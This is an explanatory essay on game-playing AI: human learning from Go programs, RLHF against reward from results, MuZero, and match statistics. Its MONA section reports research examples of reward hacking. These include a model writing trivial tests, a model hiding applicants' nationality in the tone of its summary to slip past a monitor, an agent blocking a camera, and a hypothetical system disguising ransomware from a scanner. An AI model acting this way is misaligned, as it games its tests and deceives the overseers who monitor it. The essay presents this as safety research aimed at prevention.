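One player quoted in Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* felt that his play had improved within a week of the match. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) looked for such improvement in 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. For each move, the Go program KataGo ran 10,000 simulations and estimated the chances of winning after its own preferred move and after the human's. The human move's quality score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move has a 52% chance of winning and the human's has 49%, the human move scores 97.

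The quality of professional Go players' moves changed little for 66 years and rose clearly after the programs appeared in 2016 and 2017. Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not already in their database. Before the programs, these new moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and new moves by 1.11, narrowing the gap to 0.09. New moves also began to appear earlier in games.

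Players might simply have memorised the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues ran several checks:

- They dropped the 40% or so of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves still improved.
- They looked at moves 21 to 60, because 99% of games are already unique by move 21. Quality rose there too, up to move 50.
- They examined replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choice, and these improved as well.
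- They added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the database, dated just before 2016. Human games still became new earlier than before.

The study covers only the first 60 moves of each game, where earlier work had found the learning to be concentrated. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, by a competitive Go player who writes as tuesdaybornwhale, argues that this limit changes what the result means. Go players memorise local sequences in separate corners, not whole-board positions. In one of the writer's own games, the whole-board sequence was new from move 7, but every move up to move 36 was memorised for its part of the board. Early positions also often have ten or more moves of nearly equal value, so a player can miss KataGo's first choice and still be playing a memorised pattern. On this view, professionals copied better openings but played no better in the later stages that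 decide most games.

The critique seriously weakens the checks against memorisation, since most of them treat a position as unfamiliar if the whole board is new. It is less convincing evidence that players learned nothing after move 60. As the writer notes, the winning chance hardly changes once a game is nearly decided, so the quality score may miss some late improvement.

The critique also allows a very rough conversion of the early gain into territory. The writer's own engine gives White a 60% chance of winning from an empty board, but 44% if White's compensation for moving second is one point lower, so one point is worth about 16 percentage points. An improvement of 0.60 percentage points per move, over the 30 moves each player makes in the first 60, comes to about 18 percentage points, so professionals gained about one point of territory in the opening.

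Players may have improved by some means other than memorising or understanding the programs' moves. The essayist Karlsson suggests that human rules of thumb may have held them back, and that practising heavily on concrete positions from the programs let them skip those rules. They could then improve without being able to explain why a move is good. Even if they only copied the programs, they had accepted the programs' judgment over their own traditions.

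Schut and colleagues tried to teach experts something more general than a sequence of moves. They looked for concepts in AlphaZero's network, where each position produces a long list of internal numbers, z. They compared positions along the line that AlphaZero's search preferred (z⁺) with positions along a worse line (z⁻) and solved for a list of weights v:

minimise the sum of the absolute values of v, subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ for every pair

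The result is a direction in the network's internal numbers that represents what the better lines have in common. Keeping the weights small leaves most of them at zero, so the concept depends on only a few of the numbers.

The researchers then kept only the concepts that could help a weaker version of AlphaZero choose better moves in new positions and that AlphaZero's games expressed better than human games did. The 2025 version of the work, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, compares searching for new concepts among many possible directions to looking for a needle in a haystack.

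In the human test, four leading chess grandmasters first worked without help on positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and finally solved new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set, although Schut and colleagues describe cases where players failed to pick up an idea. The test had only four players and compared each with their own earlier score, so practice with unusual positions could explain part of the gain.

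## What a program trained on expert approval would have learned

Professionals came to accept many of the programs' surprising moves, but mostly after the programs had won with them. If the reward had been professionals' approval, training would have done little to encourage such moves. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy discussed this possibility in an August 2024 post titled *RLHF is just barely RL*.

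### AlphaGo trained like a chatbot

In Karpathy's version, developers show people two Go positions and ask which they prefer. They collect perhaps 100,000 comparisons and train a reward model to predict the answers. They then use reinforcement learning to train the program to reach positions that the reward model scores highly. The reward does not depend on who wins the game.

Karpathy expected this to fail for two reasons. First, people's impressions are only a rough guide to who will win, so the program would learn to reach positions that look good to people. Second, and much worse in his view, a reward model gives unreliable scores to positions unlike its training data, and some bad positions will get very high scores by chance. Reinforcement learning would soon lead the program to those positions. Developers can label them correctly and retrain the reward model, but the program then finds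 others.

Developers would probably notice if the program exploited chance errors, because it would make strange moves and lose to amateurs. Errors that experts share are harder to notice, because the experts who grade the program would admire its play. These shared errors set the ceiling that Silver and Sutton describe. According to *The Shape of the Ask* (rustj, 2026), Silver still held this view in April 2026, when he told WIRED that dependence on human-generated data fundamentally limits language models.

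### A move that experts underrate

Suppose that in some position move A wins 55% of games and move B wins 50%, but 73% of experts prefer B, which puts B one point ahead in the reward model's scores. With RLHF's penalty for moving away from the starting model, weighted by β, the best policy is

new odds of B against A = starting odds × exp(1/β)

If the program starts by choosing each move half the time, it ends up choosing B 73% of the time when β is 1 and 98% when β is 0.25. As β approaches zero, it gets closer to always playing B, which wins 50 games in 100 instead of 55.

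A program that learns from results has to play both moves and count its wins. The usual statistical standard accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none and asks for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. By that standard, the number of games needed with each move is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.50) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

Here 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the two probabilities, the middle bracket measures how much luck there is in the results, and 0.05 is the gap between the moves. (The 2,200 games given earlier for a three-point gain would detect it only about half the time.)

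AlphaGo Zero took about 0.4 seconds per move in training, so one machine could play all 3,120 games in about three days, assuming 200 moves a game. These games are an eighth of one round of its self-play. In actual training, most positions never come up twice, and the network pools what it learns from similar ones instead of running a separate test for each.

Experts could honestly come to prefer B. If a player had tried each move 50 times, the same calculation gives B about a one-in-three chance of being level or ahead. Tradition and a few memorable games could then easily lead experts to the wrong move.

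Experts might be right to prefer B for themselves. Move A may win 55% of games, but only if the player knows how to follow it up. An expert who follows it badly might win 45%, and would do better with B. If that expert judges a program's move by imagining how they would continue, their advice will suit a human player but may not suit the program.

### The nearest experiments

No published Go or chess program appears to have learned from approval alone, with experts rating the program's own play and reinforcement learning raising the rating. The closest work in chess seems to be Wirth and Fürnkranz's *First Steps Towards Learning from Game Annotations*. Chess experts often publish games with comments on the moves and positions, but they find it hard to put an exact number on a position. Wirth and Fürnkranz turned these comments into preferences and used them to set the weights in a chess evaluation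 function. The experts were commenting on existing games, so the program had no chance to learn to please its judges.

A program can learn from comparisons without expert opinions. *DeepChess* (2017) describes a network that looks at two chess positions and picks the better one, much as a reward model picks the better of two answers. The labels came from game results, not from anyone's opinion of the positions, on the assumption that positions from games White won are on average better for White than positions from games White lost. The developers used the 386,000 decisive games in a database of 640,000, because including the draws did not help.

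AlphaGo Zero gives the best-known comparison between human data and self-play, although the human data in it were examples to copy rather than ratings. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on amateur games from the KGS server and tested both on professional games:

| | Network trained on human games | AlphaGo Zero after three days |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the professional's move | 54.3% | 49.0% |
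| Error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 |

Always predicting an even game would give an error of 0.25. One sentence in the paper says the human-trained network predicted winners better, but the paper's table of errors shows the opposite. The researchers gave predicting the winner very little weight when training that network, to stop it memorising games, so the second row is not a fair comparison. The first row is clearer. AlphaGo Zero agreed with professionals less often and played much better, and its larger version, after 40 days of training, still agreed with them only 51.3% of the time.

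During training, AlphaGo Zero found several of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, then abandoned some of them. After 47 hours it most often played a 3-3 invasion also common in professional games, but it later switched to a new variation. It was slow to learn ladders, chains of captures that can run across the whole board and that human beginners learn early. Human judges would have helped it learn ladders sooner, but they might well have marked down the new corner sequences.

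Starting from human games does not by itself keep a program at human level. Master, which won 60–0 against professionals online, began by imitating human games and then learned from self-play with the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero later beat it 89–11, but Master also used hand-made features and fast playouts, so the score does not show how much of the gap came from starting with human games. In chess, *Simulating Human Grandmasters* (2017) likewise describes evolving evaluation functions to mimic grandmasters' moves, then improving the best of them by coevolution.

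For simple programs, learning from preferences can work better than learning from results. *Preference Learning for Move Prediction and Evaluation Function Approximation in Othello* (Runarsson and Lucas, 2014) compared several training methods using the same board features. Learning from pairwise preferences produced significantly stronger play than a form of temporal difference learning, the family of methods behind TD-Gammon. One likely reason is that a preference gives information about a particular choice, while a result is a single noisy label for a whole game. This advantage matters most when the program is still much weaker than the people it learns from.

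In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, programs learned several Atari video games from people's choices between short clips of the programs' own play, without seeing the score. This is closer to Karpathy's case because people judged what the program itself did. In the driving game Enduro, the method worked better than a standard one trained on the score, because people rewarded progress towards overtaking other cars, and a program acting at random seldom overtakes any. But people can recognise good driving, so these games do not test what happens when the judges share a mistake.

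### How human judgment can produce superhuman play

Deep Blue and older versions of Stockfish beat the best human players with evaluation functions that people had written. According to Plaat, Stockfish still had hand-designed features and hand-tuned weights in 2020, and most chess programs did not tune weights automatically, though the Deep Blue team made some effort to. So a program can surpass the people whose judgment it uses without being trained on results.

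These programs could do this because of search. An evaluation function that only counts pieces gives a very low score to a queen sacrifice if it is applied right after the move. A program that looks ahead applies the function to positions many moves later. If the sacrifice forces checkmate, the search reaches the checkmate, which the rules score without human judgment. If the sacrifice wins back a queen and a rook, the piece count includes the gain. A weak player can correctly judge the position at the end of the line, even if they would never have found the move that led to it.

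Silver and Sutton's argument still holds for this example, but in a narrower form. They object to judging an action without knowing its consequences, and a chess program computes many of the consequences exactly before it uses any human judgment. Game results also influenced the human-written functions indirectly. *Simulating Human Grandmasters* describes how developers tuned these functions over years of trial and error, and so had the chance to drop ideas that did badly in play.

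This design did badly in Go. Even in chess, search corrects only errors whose consequences appear within the moves it examines. The program still relies on the human estimate to evaluate an advantage that takes 40 moves to matter, and AlphaZero later beat Stockfish with a learned evaluation. A program trained to copy another program's scores may only reach that program's level. *Expert-Driven Genetic Algorithms for Simulating Evaluation Functions* (2017) describes an evaluation function evolved to match a strong chess engine's scores, and claims that a program using it can perform as well as that engine.

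A program trained on the majority choice of many experts could also play better than any one of them. If each expert picks the better of two moves 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 85% of the time with 25 experts and about 98% with 101. But professionals read the same books and study the same games, so they share many errors, and taking a majority does not remove those.

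Delaying the judgment helps with this problem. An expert who dislikes move A might see its merits when shown the position 40 moves later, just as Fan Hui came to admire Move 37 soon after it surprised him. Later judgments depend more on what happened in the game and less on the expert's prior opinion, and after the last move the expert would only be reporting who won.

### People as judges and people as opponents

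People could also take part in training as opponents. Suppose developers replaced AlphaZero's self-play with games against human players, from beginners to experts. The rules would still decide every reward, so the program would be rewarded for winning, not for copying these players or pleasing them. It would learn whatever beat them, including strategies none of them had thought of.

People who want a program to play in a certain style can teach it that style more easily by rating its moves than by playing against it. In RLHF, a rater who prefers quiet moves just picks the quieter of two. An opponent with the same preference would have to lose on purpose whenever the program played quietly, which would not work if the program was already certain to win. Silver and Sutton compare learning from games against people to the way a dog learns, which is entirely from experience, even though people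 are part of that experience.

Human opponents would still limit the program. Suppose a trap beats beginners 90% of the time and a sound move beats them 80%. A program trained against beginners would learn the trap, which a strong player would punish. Self-play partly avoids this because the opponent improves along with the program. It is also the only practical source of enough games. At an hour each, the 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's first training run would have taken human opponents about 2,450 years of full-time work.

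### MONA: rewarding only what people can foresee

Some safety researchers think it may be worth deliberately keeping human judgment as a limit. They worry about reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes a method for preventing reward hacking that a system sets up over several steps. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

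Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise

reward now + expected future rewards

so a step that earns nothing can still be worth taking if it leads to a large reward later. MONA removes the future rewards and puts a human forecast in their place:

reward now + approval

In MONA, approval is an overseer's estimate of how much an action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must not base this estimate on what happened afterward. A system trained this way can still make long-term plans, but only ones whose steps look useful to the overseer. In Go, the immediate reward is zero until the game ends, so MONA would train a program almost entirely on expert approval.

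The researchers tested MONA in three small environments designed to contain a reward hack. Both methods received the same rewards, but MONA did not use the rewards from later steps to train earlier ones.

- **Writing tests and code.** A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering difficult cases. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made passing them easy. With MONA it earned less reward in training but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.
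- **Deciding on loans.** The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. In this artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, then used the tone to decide. With MONA it got about the best score possible without using nationality.
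- **Pushing blocks.** On a small grid, a program earned a point for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ended the attempt once it saw a block go in. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the program learned to block the camera with one of the two blocks and then push both in. With MONA, and accurate approval, it pushed in one block as intended.

These experiments show that training on results can do worse than training on approval when the model can manipulate the results. They are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice, because the researchers built a hack into each environment. In the coding test, the researchers also told the model to write incorrect solutions at first, so that training had something to improve. They left a fourth environment, in which two systems bid against each other in auctions, out of the main results because it was inconclusive. The two systems could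 have earned more by colluding, but they did not settle into collusion under either training method.

Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult, and perhaps impossible, for a program to learn Move 37 under MONA, because human overseers could not have predicted how good the move was. They argue that it was fine for AlphaGo to learn it only because Go's reward is perfectly specified, so a strange move that wins more games is a good move. When the reward may be wrong, a strange strategy that scores highly could be a good one that people never discovered, or a bad one that exploits a flaw in the scoring. They say people cannot be relied on to notice such a strategy or to tell which kind it is.

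MONA can still go beyond imitation. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each move equals its true value when an expert plays on from there, the program does at least as well as the expert from every position. If an expert wins 45% of the time after move A and 50% after move B, such a program correctly plays B. If a further round of training scored moves by the improved program's own results, the program might come to prefer A. AlphaGo Zero's training loop does roughly this, but it relies on actual results, which MONA rules out. The proof also assumes that the values are accurate. If experts only guess them, the program can learn to prefer moves the experts overrate.

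How much a program can discover therefore depends on how the overseer forms the approval. Farquhar and colleagues list several options, roughly from safest to least safe, and each would treat move A differently:

| How the overseer judges a move | What happens to move A |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the game themselves | They reject it, because they would follow it badly |
| Predicts how useful it is if the program plays on | They approve it only if they can see why it works |
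| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | They approve it if the predictor recognises its strength |
| Plays the game out in a simulator themselves | They reject it, because they win only 45% |
| Has the program play the game out in a simulator | They approve it, because the program wins 55% |

The last option gives up most of MONA's benefit. In Go it would amount to ordinary reinforcement learning, because the rules make the simulator exact. The researchers tried a similar method in the loan task, where a frozen copy of the model made the decision and the result served as the approval. The model soon learned again to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. The same objection applies to delayed ratings. In 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed showing raters the simulated outcomes of a system's answers to stop it from flattering them. Farquhar and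 colleagues warn that judging with hindsight can bring back multi-step reward hacking.

### Whether the lost discoveries are a price worth paying

The case for accepting this tradeoff is strongest when success is hard to define and mistakes are serious. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a system trained to make money that learns to send ransomware by email. The developers penalise it whenever a scanner catches the malicious code. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the system might learn to compress the code so the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code would earn no extra approval, even if the overseer had never thought of the trick. The loan experiment is a small version of the same problem, since the monitor found almost nothing wrong with the hidden signals.

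This kind of risk also weakens the conclusions people draw from Silver and Sutton's argument. Even if a system that learns from consequences can outgrow its judges, it may not use its abilities as they would want. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to Silver and Sutton, accepts their forecast about such systems but strongly disputes that they know, even in outline, how to make the systems follow human commands or care about human welfare.

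The main argument against MONA is that it may exclude the most valuable strategies. If a system could find a better drug or a cheaper way to make steel, limiting it to plans that experts already find promising would remove some of the reason for building it. The loss could be much larger than the five percentage points in the Go example, and nobody has measured it on a realistic task. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and advised developers to improve their monitoring first.

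MONA also does not prevent all reward hacking, because a system can still earn a high reward with a single bad action. In the coding task, for example, it could write code that recognises the expected tests and returns the right answers without solving the problem. It still has an incentive to persuade the overseer that a poor action is a good one, so the exploitable reward model that worried Karpathy would remain a problem. Each step also has to be small enough for the overseer to judge, which may severely limit a very capable system.

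In Go this is clearly a bad trade, because the program cannot cheat the rules and would lose strength without becoming safer. For other tasks, developers could compromise by letting a system learn from its real rewards over the next few steps and from approval for everything after that. In the block-pushing environment, looking further ahead generally improved performance when the approval was inaccurate, but it also made blocking the camera more likely. The researchers could see the number of steps at which the hacking began because they knew what to look for, but developers of a real system would have to choose that number without this knowledge.

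## Superhuman play without being given the rules

AlphaZero's search used the exact rules of the game to work out the position after every move it considered. Outside games, a program usually can't plan this way because nobody can write down how its surroundings will respond. DeepMind's MuZero instead plans with a model that it learns from its own play. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019; published in *Nature* in 2020) reports that MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi and also learned 57 Atari video games.

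### Searching inside a learned model

MuZero consists of three functions, all neural networks that DeepMind trained together:

- The representation function h turns recent observations, such as the last eight Go positions or the last 32 frames of a video game, into an array of numbers called the hidden state.
- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
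- The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities p and a value estimate v, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position.

To consider move A followed by reply B, MuZero applies h to the real position, then g with move A, then g with reply B, and finally f to the result. It never constructs the resulting board. The rest of the search works as in AlphaZero, with priors, visit counts and average values.

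The networks also replace the rules that AlphaZero's search used to exclude illegal moves and recognise the end of the game. The search may consider an illegal move, but the network soon gives such moves very low probabilities because they never occur in its training games. The search can also continue past the end of a game, so DeepMind trained the network to keep predicting the same result there.

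The search formula only works if the average values Q have a known range, but Atari scores can be of any size. MuZero rescales Q using the smallest and largest values in the current search, so DeepMind did not have to specify a range for each game.

### What the model learns to predict

For each training example, DeepMind took a position from a stored game and the five actions that followed it. MuZero encodes the position with h and applies g to the five real actions in turn. Training then reduces the loss

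loss = sum over steps 0 to 5 of (reward error + value error + policy error) + c‖θ‖²

As in AlphaZero, the policy target is the share of search visits each move received, and in board games the value target is the final result. The reward target is the reward the game gave, but DeepMind left out the reward term for board games because nothing is scored before the end.

An Atari game can last 30 minutes, so its value target looks only ten steps ahead:

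z = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γ⁹u₁₀ + γ¹⁰ν

Here u₁ to u₁₀ are the next ten rewards, ν is the search's value estimate after those rewards, and γ is 0.997, so a point scored 100 steps from now counts for about 0.74 of a point scored now.

The loss does not require the hidden state to resemble the board or the screen, so the model can ignore scenery that has no effect on the score. Its internal rules can also differ greatly from the real ones, as long as its predictions are accurate.

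### Results in board games and Atari

In Go, MuZero became slightly stronger than AlphaZero despite using a smaller network. In DeepMind's tests, it also kept pace with AlphaZero, which plans with the exact rules, when both searched for up to ten seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training. Errors in MuZero's learned model would probably have shown up in searches this long, so this is good evidence that it had learned the rules of Go well enough to plan with them.

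Researchers usually report Atari scores relative to random play and a human tester:

normalised score = (program − random) / (human − random)

In Breakout, random play scores 1.7, the human tester 30.5 and MuZero 864. On a scale where random play is 0% and the tester is 100%, MuZero's normalised score is 2,999%. Its median normalised score over the 57 Atari games was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier program, which does not plan ahead. MuZero beat the tester in 51 games. The testers were not necessarily the best players of each game, so beating them is a lower standard than beating Go champions.

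MuZero scored below the tester in six games:

| Game | Random play | Human tester | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 0 |
| Pitfall | −229 | 6,464 | 0 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 15,300 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −29,968 |
| Solaris | 1,236 | 12,327 | 57 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 0.4 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring. A program that never scores has no rewards to learn from, so its model will predict none wherever it searches. This probably explains the score of zero there, though not the scores in Skiing and Solaris, which are worse than random play.

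### What DeepMind still supplied

MuZero learned without the rules only in the sense that its search did not use them. DeepMind still supplied:

- **A real environment.** MuZero played its training games in software that applied the true rules, updated the board or screen after every action and ended the game.
- **The legal moves in the current position.** The software excluded illegal moves at the root of the search, though not further down.
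- **The true reward.** This was the game score in Atari and the result of a win, loss or draw in board games.

DeepMind also chose how to represent boards and moves, sometimes with the rules in mind. For chess, it extended the input from eight past positions to 100 so that the network could predict draws correctly.

Errors in MuZero's reward predictions have different consequences from errors in an RLHF reward model. Suppose MuZero's model wrongly predicts that a sequence of moves in Go will capture a large group of stones. The search may choose that sequence, but in the real game the group survives, MuZero loses, and the loss lowers its value estimate for such positions. In RLHF, nothing corrects the reward model's errors in this way unless people make new comparisons.

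MuZero is evidence that a system can learn how its surroundings respond to its actions well enough to plan at a superhuman level. DeepMind always gave it a true signal of success, so its results are not evidence that a system can learn what counts as success without one.

### Where the learned model fails

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how well MuZero's model predicts rewards for actions that MuZero would not normally choose. The researchers trained 20 to 30 copies on each of three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a simulated spacecraft and playing Breakout. The predictions were very accurate a step or two ahead but became less accurate further out, even for MuZero's own behaviour. They were also less accurate for sequences of actions that MuZero was unlikely to take. In the first two tasks, a model from early in training gave very inaccurate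 evaluations of the better policies the same program learned later.

To test the model on its own, He and colleagues then removed the policy prior, so that the search treated all actions alike, and replaced the value estimate with random playouts inside the model. With the learned model, this search failed completely in the landing task and in Breakout. With the prior restored, planning did better than the policy alone in the pole and landing tasks, but the gain was much smaller than with the true rules. So in MuZero the prior also keeps the search among actions whose results the model predicts well.

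This could make unusual moves harder to discover. When AlphaZero's search tries a move its network gives a 1 in 10,000 probability, the rules give the exact position that follows. MuZero has to predict the consequences with a model trained on few moves like it. MuZero can still learn the move is good if exploration noise leads it to play the move in a real training game. The experiments by He and colleagues did not include board games, though, and DeepMind's long searches in Go suggest the problem is much smaller there.

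*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) examined the hidden states by training small versions of MuZero with a decoder, an extra network that turns a hidden state back into a picture of the board or screen. On a 9-by-9 Go board and in Gomoku, where the aim is to get five stones in a row, the pictures were accurate for the first several moves ahead but blurred by the 20th. In the Atari games, small moving objects, such as the ball in Breakout, were often blurred or missing. Training the decoder alongside the rest of the system made the hidden states more likely to keep a picture of the game, so the original MuZero's hidden states may contain less of one.

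In one Gomoku search, the program considered placing a stone on an occupied point and playing on after Black had already won. White then completed five in a row too, but the value estimate still favoured Black. Across 500 games, the value estimates stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game.

Averaging in the search offsets some of the model's errors, as it did in AlphaZero. In Go, Guei and colleagues found that averaging several value estimates was more accurate than using one. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, possibly because errors built up in long imagined sequences.

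Search may matter more for training than for choosing moves afterwards. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) tested variations of MuZero and found that search helped most by producing better policy targets and more informative games to learn from. Simple, shallow searches often worked as well as more complex ones. In Go, however, MuZero's playing strength keeps rising with longer searches.

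### Later systems

Several successors to MuZero remove some of its limits. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Stochastic MuZero handles games of chance such as backgammon, and Sampled MuZero handles very large or continuous ranges of actions, such as the force a robot applies. MuZero Unplugged can learn from recorded play instead of new games, but the recordings must include the rewards.

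Other work reduces the amount of play needed. MuZero's main Atari results took 20 billion frames per game. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, which reached a median of 116% of the human score on 26 games after two hours of play in each, and exceeded the human score in 14. One of its additions trains the dynamics function to predict the hidden state computed from the next real observation. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) extended the method to continuous control and reported a large lead over Dreamer V3, which also learns a model, although its advantage over other methods shrank as they received more data.

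Recent versions mostly change the model's form. *UniZero* (2024) uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) trains one model, ScaleZero, to plan in many tasks. COMET, from *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), represents a scene as a set of separate objects instead of a single hidden state. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) studies when this kind of learning provably works in linear systems, a much simpler setting. All of these methods still learn from rewards or costs that the task supplies.

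### Video compression as a game against past results

In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues, 2022), researchers from DeepMind and Google turned video compression, which has no opponent and no rule for deciding a winner, into a contest that MuZero could win or lose.

VP9 is a widely used video format. For each frame, the encoding software picks a number from 0 to 255, where a lower number gives better quality but uses more data. The software aims for the best quality across the whole video within a size limit. This takes planning, because if a video begins with a person talking and ends with fast sports footage, using too much data on the first part will make the second look bad.

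The usual approach is to subtract a penalty from the quality score for exceeding the data limit, but no single penalty suits every video and limit. When the researchers tried this, MuZero learned to use far less data than it was allowed, and the video quality was poor.

They instead kept a moving average of MuZero's past results for each pair of video and size limit. A new attempt earned +1 if it beat that average and −1 if it did not. If either the new attempt or the average was over the limit, only the excess mattered. Otherwise the attempt with higher quality won. For example:

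| Average of past attempts | New attempt | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 38.0 quality, within the limit | 38.4 quality, within the limit | +1 |
| 38.0 quality, within the limit | 39.5 quality, 10 kilobits per second over | −1 |
| 38.0 quality, 20 kilobits per second over | 36.0 quality, 12 kilobits per second over | +1 |

MuZero's reward depends on whether it beats the average of its earlier results with the same video. Because of this, the target rises as MuZero improves, and easy and difficult videos become comparable.

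People had to make several decisions to set up this contest:

- They chose to measure quality by PSNR, which is based on the average squared difference between the original and compressed pixels.
- They put the size limit ahead of quality, so an attempt slightly over the limit loses to one within it, however much better it looks. The researchers note that small excesses are acceptable in practice.
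- They chose the system's own average as the standard to beat.
- In a second version, they gave credit for using less data, at 0.005 units of PSNR per kilobit per second. This was roughly the average exchange rate between quality and size in their training videos, and small changes to it made little difference.

The researchers trained the model to predict the quality and size of the encoded frames as well as policy, value and reward, and found these extra predictions crucial for learning how the encoder behaves.

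They compared both versions with libvpx, the standard VP9 software, on 3,062 five-second clips, each at nine size limits:

| | libvpx | MuZero | MuZero with credit for using less data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data saved at equal PSNR | – | 4.72% | 6.28% |
| Data saved at equal SSIM | – | 3.68% | 5.11% |
| Data saved at equal VMAF | – | 0.53% | 1.88% |
| Results over the limit | 64.0% | 20.3% | 16.1% |
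| Results more than 5% over | 6.1% | 2.0% | 2.3% |

In this test, MuZero used search only in training. When compressing video, it took the policy's most probable choice for each frame, because compression has to be fast. It had learned to save data for a scene change near the end of a clip, and to use more data on frames that the software uses as references for others.

The saving depends heavily on the quality measure. SSIM and VMAF are designed to reflect what viewers perceive, and by VMAF the first version saved only about half a percent. Training on wins made MuZero better at the contest people had designed, but much of the gain in PSNR may be invisible to viewers.

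The method also relies on encoding the same video many times and measuring each result exactly. The 20,000 training videos and five size limits make 100,000 pairs, and each pair needs several attempts before its average is a useful standard. Mandhane and colleagues suggest that a network could eventually predict the average for new videos. If the prediction were far too high or too low, every attempt at a video would lose or every attempt would win, and the reward could no longer be used to tell which attempts were better.

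## How a match shows that a program is better than people

Go already has a contest, whereas people had to invent one for video compression, and winning that one may mean little to viewers. A beginner who can count points can check who won a Go game between two much stronger players without knowing why any of the moves were good. If a player keeps winning with baffling moves, the moves are good enough, at least against those opponents.

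In a match, unlike in expert grading, the program also faces an opponent who is trying to beat it. Lee Sedol could choose any strategy against AlphaGo and had good reason to look for its weaknesses. A weaker player can still win some games, so the number of games matters.

### From results to ratings

The Elo system turns results into a number for each player. If A has the rating R_A and B has R_B, then

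expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, 200 points gives 76% and 400 points gives 91%. After each game the ratings change:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

In the formula, K sets how far one game can move a rating. With K at 10, a player who beats someone rated 200 points higher gains 7.6 points, because the player's expected score was only 0.24. The favourite would have gained 2.4 points for winning.

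The Elo formula is the Bradley–Terry formula from RLHF with a different unit. One point of a reward model's score equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 Elo points. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) lists the World Chess Federation, the European Go Federation and Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks language models, among the users of the Bradley–Terry model. In practice, Elo adjusts ratings after each game, while a Bradley–Terry fit finds the ratings that best explain all the games at once. Fitting all the games together suits finished programs because their strength does not change between games.

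### The record, and how much it proves

The last column of this table gives a lower bound on the program's true chance of winning a game. It is the lowest win rate at which a result this good or better would happen at least 5% of the time.

| Match | Date | Result for the program | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo against Fan Hui | October 2015 | 5–0 | 55% |
| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 4–1 | 34% |
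| Master against professionals online | Turn of 2017 | 60–0 | 95% |
| Master against Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world | May 2017 | 3–0 | 37% |
| AlphaGo Zero against the version that beat Lee | 2017 | 100–0 | 97% |
| AlphaZero against Stockfish (chess) | 2017 | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses | – |
| AlphaZero against Stockfish, rematch | 2018 | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | – |

For 60–0, the bound is the p that solves p⁶⁰ = 0.05, which is 0.951. For 4–1, it solves

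5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.05

where the first term is the chance of exactly four wins in five games and the second the chance of five. The answer is 0.343.

The most famous match in the table is therefore weak evidence by itself. If AlphaGo and Lee had been equally strong, AlphaGo would have had a 19% chance of winning at least four of the five games. The 34% bound is even consistent with AlphaGo having been about 110 Elo points weaker than Lee. People who concluded in March 2016 that programs had overtaken the best humans were right, but most of the evidence came later, from stronger versions.

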